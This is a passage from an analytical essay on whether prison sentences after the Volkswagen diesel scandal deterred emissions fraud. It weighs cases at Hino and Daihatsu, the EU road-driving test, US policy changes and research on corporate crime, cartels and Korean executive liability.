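| Daihatsu, mainly safety tests | 1989–2023 | 2023 | Loss of approval for three models | No known charges | Prison sentences |
| Toyota, safety and engine power tests | 2014–2020 | 2024 | Order to correct its procedures | No known charges | Prison sentences |

These cases vary in how strongly they count against deterrence. Daimler and Fiat Chrysler had designed their engines before September 2015 and kept selling them for some months afterwards, which shows that nobody rushed to confess but not that anyone started a new fraud. Cummins settled without admitting wrongdoing, so the allegation that it fitted defeat devices to about 630,000 engines never went to trial. If the allegation is true, it is serious evidence against deterrence, because Cummins is an American company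 whose managers could not avoid prosecution by staying in a home country abroad, and the 2019 models went on sale after both men were sentenced.

In the early 2000s, Mitsubishi admitted that it had been covering up defects such as failing brakes since the 1970s, according to Kageyama (2022). Despite the scandal, the company exaggerated its cars' fuel economy for more than a decade afterwards.

At Daihatsu, a Toyota subsidiary, an outside committee found 174 irregularities in certification tests. In some crash tests, engineers set off the airbags with a timer instead of the car's sensor. On-road emissions tests would not catch this kind of cheating.

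Investigations also tended to uncover problems beyond their original scope. A committee at Toyota Industries, which builds engines for Toyota, investigated emissions tests on forklifts and construction machinery. It also found irregularities in the power tests of three diesel car engines (Toyota, 2024).

### Why Hino's engineers carried on

Hino Motors, a truck maker that Toyota controls, falsified engine test results for nearly two decades. It discovered the problem itself while checking emissions tests on engines for North America. According to Hino (2022), the company hired outside lawyers and reported the problem to regulators, and the US Department of Justice then opened an investigation. Hino then checked its Japanese engines and admitted in March 2022 that it had falsified their results too. An outside committee later examined why the company had falsified the results.

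Fortune's *Toyota sees shares tank after truck unit admits to cheating* (2022) reported that Hino, Toyota's truck unit, had sold about 115,500 of the affected trucks in Japan. Some emitted too much NOx on the road, and others used more fuel than Hino had claimed.

Some of the cheating was in durability tests, in which the manufacturer runs an engine for a long time to show that its emissions will stay within the limits as it ages. In one test, Hino's engineers replaced part of the exhaust system midway and continued as if they had not. A short test of a new truck would probably not have exposed this.

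Hino at first said the misconduct began in about 2016. In August 2022, a committee of lawyers and a corporate adviser reported that the misconduct went back to at least October 2003, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Toyota unit falsified emissions data from at least 2003, probe finds*.

In 2016, the year after Volkswagen's fraud became public, Japan's transport ministry asked Hino whether it had committed any misconduct in its emissions and fuel tests. Hino answered falsely, as Net Zero Investor's *Hino Motors admits misconduct in emissions-related testing* reported. The people who prepared the answer were in much the same position as Volkswagen's employees in October 2014, except that they could see what had happened to Volkswagen after it lied.

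The cheating also continued after the prison sentences. Hino recalled almost 47,000 vehicles built between April 2017 and March 2022, according to Philkotse's *Hino Motors falsified emissions data as far back as 2003*. When the company pleaded guilty in the US in 2025, it admitted submitting false applications to American regulators, including the EPA, until 2019, more than a year after Schmidt was sentenced.

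The committee blamed the way Hino treated its engineers. According to the IET's *Toyota unit reveals it faked emissions data for 20 years*, the engineers felt unable to challenge their superiors, feared missing strict targets, and falsified results to meet them. They then had to cover up what they had done. Lincoln Daily News quoted a description of Hino as a place where people were "unable to say what they cannot do". Hino's president, Satoshi Ogiso, said the company had put growth ahead of quality and compliance since about 2000.

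This resembles the earlier hypothetical manager who cheats to keep his job. An engineer at Hino faced his boss's anger straight away, while punishment, as far as he knew, would probably never come. The explanation deserves some caution, though, because Hino commissioned the committee, and blaming the company's culture conveniently spares everyone who took part from naming the person who gave the order. TFLtruck's *Toyota Subsidiary Hino Motors Investigation Reveals False Emissions Data* (2022) reported that the committee did at least blame a failure of management, and not only the engineers.

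The committee also missed some of the misconduct, and the transport ministry found further violations when it inspected Hino later that August. Akio Toyoda, then Toyota's president, said Hino had "once again betrayed" its stakeholders, according to Toyota. In September the ministry issued a correction order, which Toyota (2022) called "quite a strict" measure. The order required Hino to change its procedures and did not punish any individual.

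### Cheating that nobody has found

Official checks have found few problems since on-road tests began. The JRC, the European Commission's research service, tested cars on sale in Europe in 2023 and found no failures in the standard laboratory and on-road tests. Manufacturers selling cars in Britain must test vehicles already in use and report the results. None reported a failure in 2025, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *ISC annual report 2025*.

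The British result is weaker evidence than the JRC's because the manufacturers did the testing themselves. A company that lies in its original application can also lie in a follow-up report, as Hino did in 2016. The JRC found one car that failed a durability test, the kind of test Hino had rigged. Bernard and colleagues also warned that the cleanest cars in their survey were still young, and that nobody yet knew how well their emission controls would age.

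Roadside instruments can miss problems too. Yang and colleagues estimated the lowest level each instrument could reliably detect. In Kraków it was 3.78 grams of NOx per kilogram of fuel, about four times what Ježek Brecelj and colleagues measured for the newest diesels in Slovenia. A new car in Kraków could therefore have emitted several times as much as it should without standing out in a single reading. Large samples still show that new diesels are clean on the whole, but they are poor at identifying a single rigged model.

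Even more fraud goes unseen because it takes years to come to light. Volkswagen's was exposed nine years after engineers began work on the software, and Hino's after more than 18. A fraud that began in 2018, just after the American sentences, would surface in 2027 if it lasted as long as Volkswagen's and in 2036 if it lasted as long as Hino's. The shortage of known cases that began after 2017 is therefore not evidence that managers became more honest.

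Regulators and companies searched much harder for cheating once they knew what Volkswagen had done, and they found frauds that had been running for years. The long list of cases that came to light after 2015 therefore does not show that more people were cheating. Nobody knows what share of manufacturers falsified tests before 2015 or what share does so now, so it is impossible to say whether cheating became rarer.

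The fourth premise therefore holds for the exhaust of new European diesels, which became much cleaner from about 2018. It remains unproven for carmakers' honesty, and a strong version of it is false. The threat of prison may have prevented some new frauds, but it did not stop staff at Hino and Daihatsu from continuing to cheat.

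## Whether prison, fines or new tests explain the change

New European diesels became much cleaner at about the time an American judge sent Liang and Schmidt to prison, but too much else was happening for the timing to show that prison was the cause. Within six weeks of the EPA's accusation in September 2015, the agency had started looking for other defeat devices and EU governments had agreed on limits for a test on public roads. Lost sales, record penalties and arrests followed over the next two years.

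Researchers usually isolate a cause by comparing people it affected with similar people it did not. Carmakers offer no such comparison group, because every company that sold diesels in Europe had to pass the new road test, and managers at all of them could read about Schmidt's sentence. The Volkswagen scandal also happened only once, so nobody can check what would have followed a more lenient sentence. Researchers can still work out what each cause should have changed, in which cars and by when.

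| Date | Event | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| January 2011 | European Commission sets up a working group on a road test | Detection |
| May 2015 | First EU vote on the road test, for monitoring only | Detection |
| 18 September 2015 | EPA accuses Volkswagen | Detection and reputation |
| 25 September 2015 | EPA announces extra tests for defeat devices | Detection |
| 28 October 2015 | EU governments agree on binding road limits | Detection |
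| June 2016 | US civil settlement of up to $14.7 billion | Corporate cost |
| January 2017 | Volkswagen agrees to a $2.8 billion criminal fine, and US agents arrest Schmidt | Corporate penalty and personal threat |
| 25 August 2017 | Liang receives 40 months in prison | Personal sanction |
| 1 September 2017 | Road limits take effect for new models | Detection |
| 6 December 2017 | Schmidt receives seven years in prison | Personal sanction |
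| June 2018 | Munich authorities arrest Stadler | Personal threat |
| September 2019 | Road limits take effect for all new cars | Detection |
| 2023 | First German convictions, with suspended sentences | Personal sanction |

Liang was sentenced one week before the road limits took effect, too late to influence the design of the first models that had to meet them.

### The European road test

Work on the road test began long before anyone outside Volkswagen and its suppliers knew about the fraud. The Joint Research Centre's *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023) dates the first studies to 2007, a year after Volkswagen's engineers started on the American engine. According to the regulation's text on EUR-Lex, the Commission set up its working group in January 2011, and in October 2012 the group chose portable analysers like those the West Virginia team later used. The vote of May 2015 only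 required manufacturers to measure and report emissions, according to DieselNet's technical guide *EU*. The European Court of Auditors found that the scandal then sped up the rest of the legislation.

In the Real Driving Emissions test, or RDE, a car carries an analyser through ordinary traffic in town, in the country and on the motorway. Its average NOx must stay below a limit both for the whole trip and for the urban part. That limit is the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre multiplied by a conformity factor (CF), which sets how far a car may exceed it on the road:

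$$\text{road limit} = CF \times 80 \text{ mg/km}$$

| Stage | Conformity factor | Road limit (mg/km) | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro 6d-TEMP | 2.1 | 168 | September 2017 for new models, September 2019 for all new cars |
| Euro 6d | 1.43 | 114 | January 2020 for new models, January 2021 for all new cars |
| Euro 6e | 1.1 | 88 | September 2023 |

The factor of 2.1 gave manufacturers time to adapt, according to EUbusiness. Governments agreed on 1.5 for the second stage, to allow for measurement errors, but a vote in March 2018 lowered it to 1.43 before it took effect.

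If the road test was the main cause, emissions should have dropped sharply in the first cars that had to pass it, whoever made them. The roadside surveys found that pattern, and so did the Joint Research Centre, which has tested 117 cars on the road since 2015. About 90 of them were approved under the new rules, and every one of those met its road limit. Most of the older diesels emitted up to several grams per kilometre. The centre helped develop the test and so has an interest in its success, but the surveys in Brussels and Slovenia found the same sharp drop.

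The European Court of Auditors cites figures from the German motoring club ADAC showing that 463 types of diesel car from 28 brands had met the first road limit by November 2018. The auditors say these cars could not have passed without better exhaust treatment, such as urea injection. Engineers have to find room for a urea tank and redesign the exhaust, so much of this work must have started before August 2017.

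Some of the improvement may predate the scandal. In October 2015 the testing company Emissions Analytics reported in *EU decision on emissions testing sets route to cleaner, healthier cities* that the latest Euro 6 diesels emitted 49 per cent less than Euro 5 models. Nick Molden, its chief executive, thought manufacturers had anticipated the road test. He may be right, but the laboratory limit had also just fallen by 56 per cent, which could explain the improvement by itself.

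In Becker's formula, prison and fines increase the penalty for getting caught, whereas a compulsory road test can remove the gain from cheating, because a manufacturer cannot sell a model that fails. Even a manager who did not fear prison would have to build a cleaner car or find a way to cheat on the road test too. Cheating is harder on the road because the software has no fixed pattern of speeds to recognise, but it may still be possible. The test does not cover aggressive driving or temperatures below −7 °C, and the auditors warn that manufacturers could tune their cars to its boundaries.

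Because the limits were phased in, older models also serve as a rough comparison group. Between September 2017 and September 2019, a carmaker could sell new models that had to pass the road test alongside older ones that did not. The same managers were responsible for both and had heard the same news from Detroit. Fear of prison should have affected both sets of cars, but in the surveys the big improvement came between the older models and the new ones. The comparison is imperfect because a frightened manager might still have left an older model unchanged if he believed it was legal and it was due to be replaced.

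### Extra tests in the United States

The EPA changed its testing a week after accusing Volkswagen. Bunker (2015), in *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*, told manufacturers to expect tests under any conditions likely in normal driving, in addition to the standard tests. He did not say which speeds or routes the agency would use, so software like Volkswagen's would have had no known test pattern to recognise.

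Before that, the agency had little chance of catching anyone. It tested only a few dozen vehicles a year itself, according to a congressional research report republished by the Federation of American Scientists. Neither those tests nor the ones that manufacturers had to run on cars already in use had pointed to Volkswagen.

More screening should first expose old frauds and then discourage new ones. The Fiat Chrysler, Daimler and Cummins cases all came to light between 2017 and 2019, which fits the first prediction. The second prediction is much harder to check, because newer frauds may still be hidden. If the allegation against Cummins is true, the warning did not deter that company.

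### The size of the fines

The effect of prison is harder to separate from that of the fines than from that of the new tests. American authorities fined Volkswagen and imprisoned two of its employees, and the largest penalties came within a year of the two prison sentences. A manager at BMW who became more careful in 2018 might have been thinking of Schmidt's sentence, the $2.8 billion fine or both.

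European penalties were too light to explain much of the change. The European Court of Auditors found that, by February 2019, no EU country had penalised a manufacturer for breaking the rules on vehicle approval. The European Commission had opened proceedings against Czechia, Greece and Lithuania for having no system of penalties, and against Germany, Spain, Luxembourg and the UK for failing to penalise Volkswagen. Some countries used other laws, but the sums were small apart from the German orders, which were mostly disgorgement of profits. Italy fined the group €5 million, and the Netherlands fined it €450,000, the most that Dutch consumer law allowed.

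American fines could have frightened European companies that sold cars in the US. But American fines and prison sentences should have mattered much less to Renault, which did not sell cars there. The Joint Research Centre chose its cars to represent the European market and found no failures among those approved under the road test. The improvement therefore does not seem to have depended on exposure to American courts.

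Fines may still have added to the effect of the tests. A bill the size of Volkswagen's outweighs the company's estimated gain from the fraud only if the chance of getting caught is above about 7 per cent, and road tests could raise the chance above that level. The fine alone would have deterred few companies that felt sure nobody would test their cars on the road.

### Lost sales and reputation

The scandal also hurt companies that had nothing to do with it. Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (*Firms and Collective Reputation*, 2023) measured the damage to German carmakers other than Volkswagen. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in sales for an affected group with the change for a group that should have escaped the effect. The second group shows roughly what would have happened to the first without the scandal. They also estimated a model of demand to put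 a monetary value on changes in buyers' opinions.

Bachmann and colleagues found that buyers valued the other German companies' cars at $2,057 less on average, and that annual sales of those cars were 34.6 per cent lower as a result. The sales figure compares actual sales with an estimate of what the companies would otherwise have sold, so it depends on the model as well as the data. A simple comparison between carmakers could exaggerate the damage, because a buyer who chose a Toyota over a BMW would lower one company's sales and raise the other's, but a demand model can allow for such switching. Even if the true loss was half as large, it would still be substantial.

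This finding does not necessarily mean that the threat of lost sales deters fraud. If buyers punish all German carmakers for what one of them did, a company gains less by being honest and loses less by cheating, because its rivals bear part of the damage. Honest companies then have a strong reason to want a test that shows buyers which cars are clean. Concern for their reputations could therefore have led manufacturers to accept road tests even without the threat of prison.

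The damage to Volkswagen's own sales did not last either. According to The Brussels Times' *Europe's car market grew by 5.4% over the past 10 months* (2026), the company led the EU market between January and October 2026 with 26.1 per cent of new cars. A manager planning a fraud today could conclude that buyers forgive even a famous one within about a decade.

Diesel itself fared much worse. JATO's *Diesel in Europe in 2017* puts its share of new European cars at 43.8 per cent that year, down from a peak of 54.9 per cent in 2011. JATO's *Diesel car registrations in Europe post their lowest market share since 2001* reports a further fall to 36 per cent in 2018 and attributes it to both the scandal and the threat of city bans. In the EU, diesel's share was 6.9 per cent in the first ten months of 2026.

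German buyers were slow to abandon diesel. Argus Media's *Will diesel car sales rebound in Europe?* dates the decline to mid-2016 and its acceleration to 2017, when cities began to restrict diesels. Diesel's market share rose again in the first half of 2019. Fear of being barred from cities seems to have mattered at least as much as anger at Volkswagen.

The collapse in sales reduced the total NOx from new cars, but it does not directly explain why new diesels emitted so much less per kilometre. It could have lowered the average if manufacturers dropped their cheapest and dirtiest diesels first. But falling demand alone gives a company little reason to spend more on exhaust treatment, and without a road test manufacturers might well have kept the cheap, dirty models instead.

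### Europe and the United States compared

If fear of prison was the main cause, conduct should have improved most where managers were most likely to go to prison. American courts had imprisoned two people by the end of 2017, but German courts convicted nobody until 2023. European diesels still became much cleaner from about 2018, while the case against Cummins, an American company, covers models up to 2019.

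This comparison is weaker evidence against the prison argument than it first appears. Liang and Schmidt were Germans working for a German company, and engineers in Munich or Stuttgart may have followed their cases more closely than engineers in Detroit. Stadler's arrest in June 2018 made the threat of prison more immediate in Germany, but by then the road test had been in force for nine months. The US is also a poor place to look for a similar clean-up, because diesels make up only a small share of its car sales.

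In Europe the tests changed while the threat of jail for managers remained remote, so the improvement in cars there is much better evidence for the effect of new tests than for the effect of prison. The case for prison would look stronger if cars had improved in a country that threatened managers with jail but did not change its tests.

### Whether managers elsewhere took notice

Emissions data can only indirectly test the third premise, that managers at other firms noticed the sentences and felt more at risk. Better evidence would be engineers' estimates of the chance of prison, made before and after August 2017, or a case in which someone refused an order because of what happened to Schmidt. A rise in compliance spending would be weaker evidence, since a company might spend more out of fear of fines. Without stronger evidence, the premise is unproven.

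The evidence from other carmakers is mixed. Mercedes removed its prohibited device before anyone had gone to prison, so its managers may have been reacting to Volkswagen's exposure but not to the sentences. Hino kept lying to American regulators after the sentences, so either the people responsible had not heard about Schmidt's punishment or it did not deter them.

It might be hard to separate fear of prison from fear of discovery, even with a perfect survey. An engineer who learns of Schmidt's sentence also learns that a university team with a $69,000 budget caught one of the world's largest companies, and either fact could make him more careful.

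### The American retreat

Since late 2025 the US government has made prison less likely for another kind of emissions offence, involving aftermarket defeat devices. Garages and parts suppliers use these devices to disable the emissions controls on vehicles that customers already own. Owners want them because they can increase power and mileage. CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating* cites a 2020 EPA study, which found that people had removed the controls from about 550,000 diesel pickup trucks over a decade, nearly as many vehicles as Volkswagen sold in the US with its cheating software.

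After the Volkswagen scandal, the first Trump administration prioritized cases over aftermarket devices that disable emission controls, and the Biden administration continued to prosecute them, but the second Trump administration changed course. In November 2025 President Trump pardoned Troy Lake, a Wyoming mechanic who had served seven months in prison for conspiring to disable emission controls. In January 2026 Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche ordered federal prosecutors to drop pending criminal cases over aftermarket devices and bring no more. CBS News reported that the order could affect more than a dozen cases and over 20 investigations. The EPA's head of enforcement also told staff to stop criminal investigations.

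The new policy rests on defence lawyers' argument that tampering with the software in a vehicle's onboard diagnostic system can only be a civil offence, because the Clean Air Act does not require anyone to maintain that software. The EPA's career lawyers disagreed, and no appeal court had ruled on the argument when Blanche issued his order. The Department of Justice publicly gave other reasons, including efficient use of resources and "avoiding overcriminalization", as National Law Review's *DOJ Curbs Criminal Prosecutions for Motor Vehicle Tampering* (2026) reported. Offenders can still face civil penalties, according to E&E News' *DOJ ends criminal prosecutions of vehicle emissions ‘defeat devices’*.

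The government has also been lenient with people and companies already convicted. In March 2026 a court ended the probation of Rudy's Performance Parts early and cancelled its unpaid criminal fines. The government did not oppose this, according to Sidley (2026), the law firm that represented the company. In July Trump pardoned nine more people convicted over emissions tampering (Guillén 2026, *Trump issues Clean Air Act pardons for diesel mechanics*).

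For a mechanic who disables emission controls, the risk of a federal prison sentence has fallen almost to zero. A manager at a carmaker is less protected, because the policy does not cover lying to regulators to get a car approved. Prosecutors could still use the conspiracy charge that accounted for five of Schmidt's seven years. But deterrence depends on what managers believe, and some may conclude from the pardons that the government no longer considers emissions fraud a serious crime. Others may expect a pardon if they are convicted.

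Prison is therefore a fragile deterrent, because a new administration can stop prosecuting and a president can pardon. Politicians and courts can also weaken tests. Cynthia Lummis, the senator who pressed for Lake's pardon, has championed a bill to end the EPA's power to regulate vehicle emissions. The EU's General Court ruled in December 2018 that the Commission had no authority to set the conformity factors by itself, according to DieselNet, although the road test survived.

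### Whether fear made companies accept the tests

Supporters of the prison argument could concede that road tests cleaned up the cars but reply that fear of prison made the tests possible. On this view, managers who might otherwise have fought the new rules, or cheated on them too, cooperated because they had seen Schmidt go to prison. If so, the tests would not be a rival explanation, because prison would be partly responsible for them.

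The dates do not support the first part of that reply. The Commission was planning the road test years before the scandal, and governments agreed on binding limits before any Volkswagen employee had pleaded guilty. Carmakers did not act as if they were frightened, either. Transport & Environment, a campaign group, reported that they opposed the new test rules and tried to weaken them. In October 2015, weeks after Volkswagen's exposure, governments allowed emissions of more than twice the laboratory limit, which DW described as an industry-friendly compromise. A commissioner told the European Parliament (2016) that she had wanted stricter limits but could not convince the member states.

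The prospect of having no 2016 diesels to sell in the US, rather than the threat of prosecution or prison, seems to have made Volkswagen confess.

The second part of the reply, that fear stopped managers from cheating on the new tests, is more plausible. Since May 2016, European manufacturers have had to declare all the software strategies that affect a car's emissions, so a manager who hides one can no longer claim as easily that he was using a loophole. The threat of prison may well make managers more honest in these declarations. But the road test is also hard to cheat, so the clean results of the Joint Research Centre's 90 cars cannot show how much of the honesty was due to fear.

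Tests that a roadside check cannot verify are better evidence of whether prison deters, because what restrains engineers there is mainly fear of the consequences of being caught. Engineers at Hino and Daihatsu kept cheating after the American sentences, but they worked in Japan, far from American police, and might have behaved differently if a Japanese court had imprisoned someone like them.

The road test explains both when emissions improved and which cars became cleaner, so the fifth premise, that nothing explains the improvement better than prison, fails for emissions. Prison may have made some managers more honest about their tests, but that part of the argument still depends on the third premise, which is unproven.

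## What research on other corporate offences shows about personal punishment

Researchers cannot isolate the effect of prison using the Volkswagen case alone, but studies of other corporate offences, from water pollution to price-fixing, cover many more cases. Most find that punishment alone has little measurable effect. The best evidence that prison deters comes from American price-fixing law, which also offers immunity to the first conspirator who confesses.

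### Punishment, inspections and combinations

*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 265 studies of laws, penalties and inspections aimed at corporate crime. The studies ranged from laboratory experiments to analyses of court records, and the reviewers averaged the results of similar ones.

The table shows average results for the studies that reported a correlation, which is a number between −1 and 1. A positive figure means more enforcement went with less offending. Chance could explain any result whose interval includes zero. The two lower limits shown as 0.00 are just above zero.

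| Measure | Who offended | Results averaged | Mean correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment alone | Individuals | 11 | 0.03 | −0.08 to 0.14 |
| Punishment alone | Companies | 10 | 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Inspection and regulation | Individuals | 2 | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.19 |
| Inspection and regulation | Companies | 18 | −0.06 | −0.18 to 0.06 |
| Several measures together | Individuals | 5 | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.19 |
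| Several measures together | Companies | 6 | 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.22 |

Punishment alone had no reliable effect on companies or individuals. Combinations of measures had a reliable but small effect, with a correlation of 0.11, which accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in offending.

The results for inspections conflict. The 18 correlations for companies suggest no benefit, but eight studies that compared groups of companies found a large one, averaging 0.87 standard deviations. Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016), in *What Works?*, repeated the analysis with 80 results from 58 studies. Again, only combinations of measures consistently deterred both companies and individuals. They thought regular inspections could also have a large effect, especially if regulators helped companies understand the rules.

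Most of these studies compared companies at one point in time, which can make enforcement look useless even when it works. Regulators inspect and punish the worst offenders most, so punishment and offending tend to appear together. Braithwaite's reply to the 2016 review, *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016), praised the review's thoroughness but noted that most of the underlying tests had limits.

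The reviews also do not separate prison from other punishments. The "individuals" in the table are the people who offended, and they might only have been fined. For financial crime, Simpson and colleagues found a hint that penalties on companies worked better than penalties on individuals. This is only slight evidence against the argument that prison deters executives, because few studies allowed the comparison.

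### What managers know about other firms' penalties

Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005), in *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, tested whether managers hear about penalties at other companies. They used eight pollution cases that the EPA had publicised in 2000, with penalties ranging from fines to 41 months in prison, and telephoned the people responsible for environmental compliance at other sites in the same industries and areas. Of those contacted, 80 per cent agreed to take part, giving a sample of 233.

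Only 42 per cent recognised the case from their own industry. More remembered a fine somewhere, with 89 per cent recalling one on a company and 64 per cent one on an individual, but only 31 per cent remembered a prison sentence. Fewer people would be expected to remember a prison sentence, because they are rarer than fines. But if two-thirds of compliance staff cannot recall a single example, the threat of prison is unlikely to influence them much.

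They did not think prison likely, either. Asked about a violation like the one in their industry's case, the typical respondent put the chance of detection at 70 per cent. Just over half thought that the owner or operator, once caught, had at most a 10 per cent chance of going to prison. A manager who held both views would put the overall chance of prison at no more than

$$0.7 \times 0.1 = 7\%$$

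By contrast, 92 per cent of respondents thought a company that was caught would probably be fined. They thought the offence was far more likely to be discovered than to send an individual to prison.

Even so, 63 per cent said that news of a penalty elsewhere had at some point led them to act. Most had reviewed their compliance programmes, and about a third had changed equipment. The odds of having acted were about 2.7 times higher for each specific case a respondent could describe, up to two. If fear was the reason, people who thought detection and a fine more likely should have been more likely to have acted, but they were not. Thornton and colleagues suggest that penalties mostly remind law-abiding firms to check their procedures, and reassure them that competitors who cheat get caught. Conscientious managers may also remember more cases and do more about them.

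A reminder of this kind helps a company that breaks the rules by accident. Volkswagen's supervisors knew what their software did, so they did not need reminding. The survey provides little evidence about people like them, because the researchers could not ask respondents how likely they were to commit the offence themselves.

*Motivating Management* (Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan, 2005), a companion study based on interviews, found that years of steady inspection and enforcement influenced managers far more than any single penalty. Small and medium-sized firms worried about punishment much more than large ones did. About 70 per cent of the sites in the telephone survey had fewer than 100 employees, so the survey may overstate how strongly a large carmaker would react.

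*Environmental Management Responses to Punishment* gave environmental managers at businesses regulated under the US Clean Water Act hypothetical choices in which the size and likelihood of a fine varied. The managers responded as strongly to a larger fine as to a more likely one, as Becker's formula predicts for someone who values every euro equally. Nagin's conclusion that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity comes mostly from research on ordinary crime, and this result suggests that it may not hold for corporate fines. Because the scenarios involved only fines, the result does not show that longer prison terms would deter as well as more likely ones.

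### Prison and immunity for price-fixers

A cartel is a group of competitors who secretly agree to fix prices, rig bids or divide up customers. Since 1890, American law has allowed judges to imprison the people responsible, but nobody served time for it in the first seventy years. In 1974 Congress made the offence a felony with a maximum of three years in prison, and since 2004 the maximum has been ten. The number of people sentenced to at least a year rose from 27 in the 1990s to 50 in the following decade.

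Werden, Hammond and Barnett (2011), in *Deterrence and Detection of Cartels*, make the case for prison. All three worked for the Antitrust Division, the part of the US Department of Justice that prosecutes cartels. They say that defendants would gladly pay all their money to avoid prison. They also cite a senior executive who told a former head of the division that a company can look after a manager who loses only money, but that once his liberty is at stake, "there is nothing that the company can do for me".

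This is good evidence of how executives feel once prosecutors have caught them, but weaker evidence of what they think when they join a cartel and expect to get away with it. Schmidt, for example, still lied to regulators after his slide about a possible indictment.

Werden and colleagues also argue that imprisoning offenders shows that society condemns an act, while fining them does not. They cite 1996 survey research by Paternoster and Simpson, which found that potential white-collar offenders weigh what they could gain and lose but also consider whether the act is wrong. If so, prison might deter some managers who think they could get away with the offence.

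The threat of prison also helps prosecutors find cartels. Under a 1993 policy of the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division, the first company to report a cartel that the division does not yet know about automatically escapes prosecution if it cooperates, as do any employees who cooperate. Since 1994, individuals whose employer stays silent have also been able to apply for leniency.

The hypothetical manager described earlier kept quiet about his cheating because confessing would have left him worse off than staying silent. Immunity for the first person to confess changes his choice, because he can avoid criminal punishment by confessing first. He also has to worry that somebody at a rival company will confess before him and give evidence that could send him to prison, so a heavier sentence gives him more reason to confess.

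The terms of an immunity offer affect how well it works. An earlier version of the policy, from 1978, attracted about one application a year and uncovered no significant cartels. By contrast, Werden and colleagues trace more than 90 per cent of the fines imposed since 1996 to investigations that immunity applicants assisted. Some of those applicants came forward after an investigation had begun, so the figure is not the share of cartels that immunity uncovered.

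### Did price-fixers offend again?

American prosecutors used to let foreign executives avoid prison in return for pleading guilty and cooperating. That practice ended with the prosecution of a worldwide vitamin cartel. On 23 July 1999 a court sentenced a Swiss manager to four months in prison, and within a year five more foreigners had gone to prison for three to five months.

Three officials from the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division, Werden, Hammond and Barnett (2011), searched its records for repeat offenders. In *Recidivism Eliminated*, they report that no person or company convicted of a cartel offence in the US since 1999 went on to join another cartel that American authorities prosecuted, which they attribute to the use of prison sentences.

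Werden and colleagues were answering the economist John Connor, who had argued that repeat offending was common and rising. Connor counted every company that had taken part in more than one international cartel anywhere between 1990 and 2009, and found six that had each taken part in at least 20. He included cartels that a company had joined before its first conviction, and he combined the records of companies that merged. Werden and colleagues counted only companies that joined a new cartel after a conviction.

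The second definition is better for judging whether a conviction deters, but it excludes one relevant case. In July 2001 an American court sentenced an affiliate of the chemicals group Akzo Nobel for its part in one cartel. Another affiliate had joined a second cartel, over hydrogen peroxide, in 1998 and stayed in it until December 2001. Werden and colleagues do not count this as a relapse because the affiliate joined before the sentence, even though the first conviction did not make the group leave the second cartel at once.

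Even if no punished executive reoffended, that would show only that punishment deterred those who received it, not managers elsewhere. Any deterrent effect would also be hard to attribute to prison alone, because fines rose sharply in the same period and the new immunity policy made detection more likely. Courts imposed the first $100 million cartel fine in 1996 and 17 more of at least that size by 2011.

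Evidence from cartels that avoided the US is more useful. Werden and colleagues say that members of international cartels told the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division many times that they had fixed prices around the world but not in the US, because they were afraid of going to jail. This compares the same managers, at the same time, in places with and without a serious threat of prison. No such comparison exists for the car industry. American law also exposed their companies to heavy fines and to lawsuits for three times the victims' losses, but these witnesses gave jail as their reason for avoiding the US.

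They had a motive to say so, because anyone talking to American prosecutors benefits from claiming that the cartel never operated in the US. But the division had other ways to check such claims, and several independent accounts are harder to dismiss than one. Their accounts are still the best evidence that prison deters managers who have not yet been punished.

### Fining managers instead of firms

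In a laboratory experiment, researchers can change who pays a fine while keeping everything else the same. The OECD's *Cartel deterrence and the labour market for managers* describes an experiment of this kind that researchers ran at the University of Exeter in 2018. In the main phase, 288 volunteers played managers in groups of four. Each chose a price between zero and ten, and the seller with the lowest price won the whole market. They could discuss prices only if all four agreed to talk, which counted as forming a cartel.

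In one version there was no law against cartels. In two others, an authority checked markets at random and fined any cartel it found. The fine was 35 per cent of the firm's revenue in one and 35 per cent of the manager's pay in the other. Without a law, cartels were active 96 per cent of the time. Fines on firms cut this to 59 per cent and fines on managers cut it to 63 per cent, and the difference between those two figures could be due to chance.

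The result surprised the researchers, whose model predicted that managers with smaller bonuses would form cartels if only the firm paid the fine, but not if they had to pay it personally. In the experiment, who paid made no clear difference. The volunteers earned about £13 each and could not go to prison, so the experiment cannot show how executives respond to a threat of jail. It does suggest that moving a fine from the firm to the manager adds little deterrence, which fits the prosecutors' view that prison differs from any fine.

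### A Korean law aimed at chief executives

South Korea made a much larger change in January 2022. Under its Serious Accidents Punishment Act, courts can imprison chief executives and other senior officers after a serious accident if the company's safety system was inadequate. Courts can also fine these officers up to 1 billion won, according to the International Bar Association's *Country Updates* (2024).

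The law at first covered only larger construction projects and businesses with at least 50 employees. Researchers can therefore use the difference-in-differences design that Bachmann and colleagues applied to car sales, with the exempt smaller businesses as the comparison group.

But this design measures the effect of the whole law, which also increased companies' liability. Asia Business Daily's *Companies Busy 'Expanding Safety Organizations' Ahead of Serious Accident Punishment Act Enforcement* lists corporate fines of up to 5 billion won and damages of up to five times the loss. The larger businesses faced personal and corporate liability from the same day, so if their accident rates fell, the comparison could not show whether executives feared for themselves or for their companies.

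Companies expanded their safety departments before the law took effect, partly because none wanted to become the first case, and they were particularly worried that a chief executive could be detained. The first verdict was a suspended sentence. In the second, a court jailed the head of a steel company for a year, Asia Business Daily reported. He had already been fined three times for safety violations, which evidently had not been enough to prevent a death.

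Attention did not necessarily make workplaces safer. Asia Business Daily's *Busy Preparing 'Bulletproof Documents' for the Boss* reported that fatal accidents continued while staff prepared paperwork to protect their chief executives. Personal liability can lead people to collect proof that they followed procedure, which is easier than fixing the danger. Asia Business Daily's *Keimyung University Professor Kyunghyun Kim's Team Empirically Analyzes* reported that the team's study also linked the law's introduction to lower long-term corporate investment, including spending on environmental and social goals.

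A change in American policy might have shown the effect of personal liability more clearly if prosecutors had carried it out. In 2015 the US Department of Justice told them to focus on the individuals behind corporate crime. The Nation reported that this brought no measurable change in the number of individuals prosecuted. Rod Rosenstein, then the department's second-ranking official, conceded that prosecutors had not always enforced the policy strictly because that would have delayed settlements.

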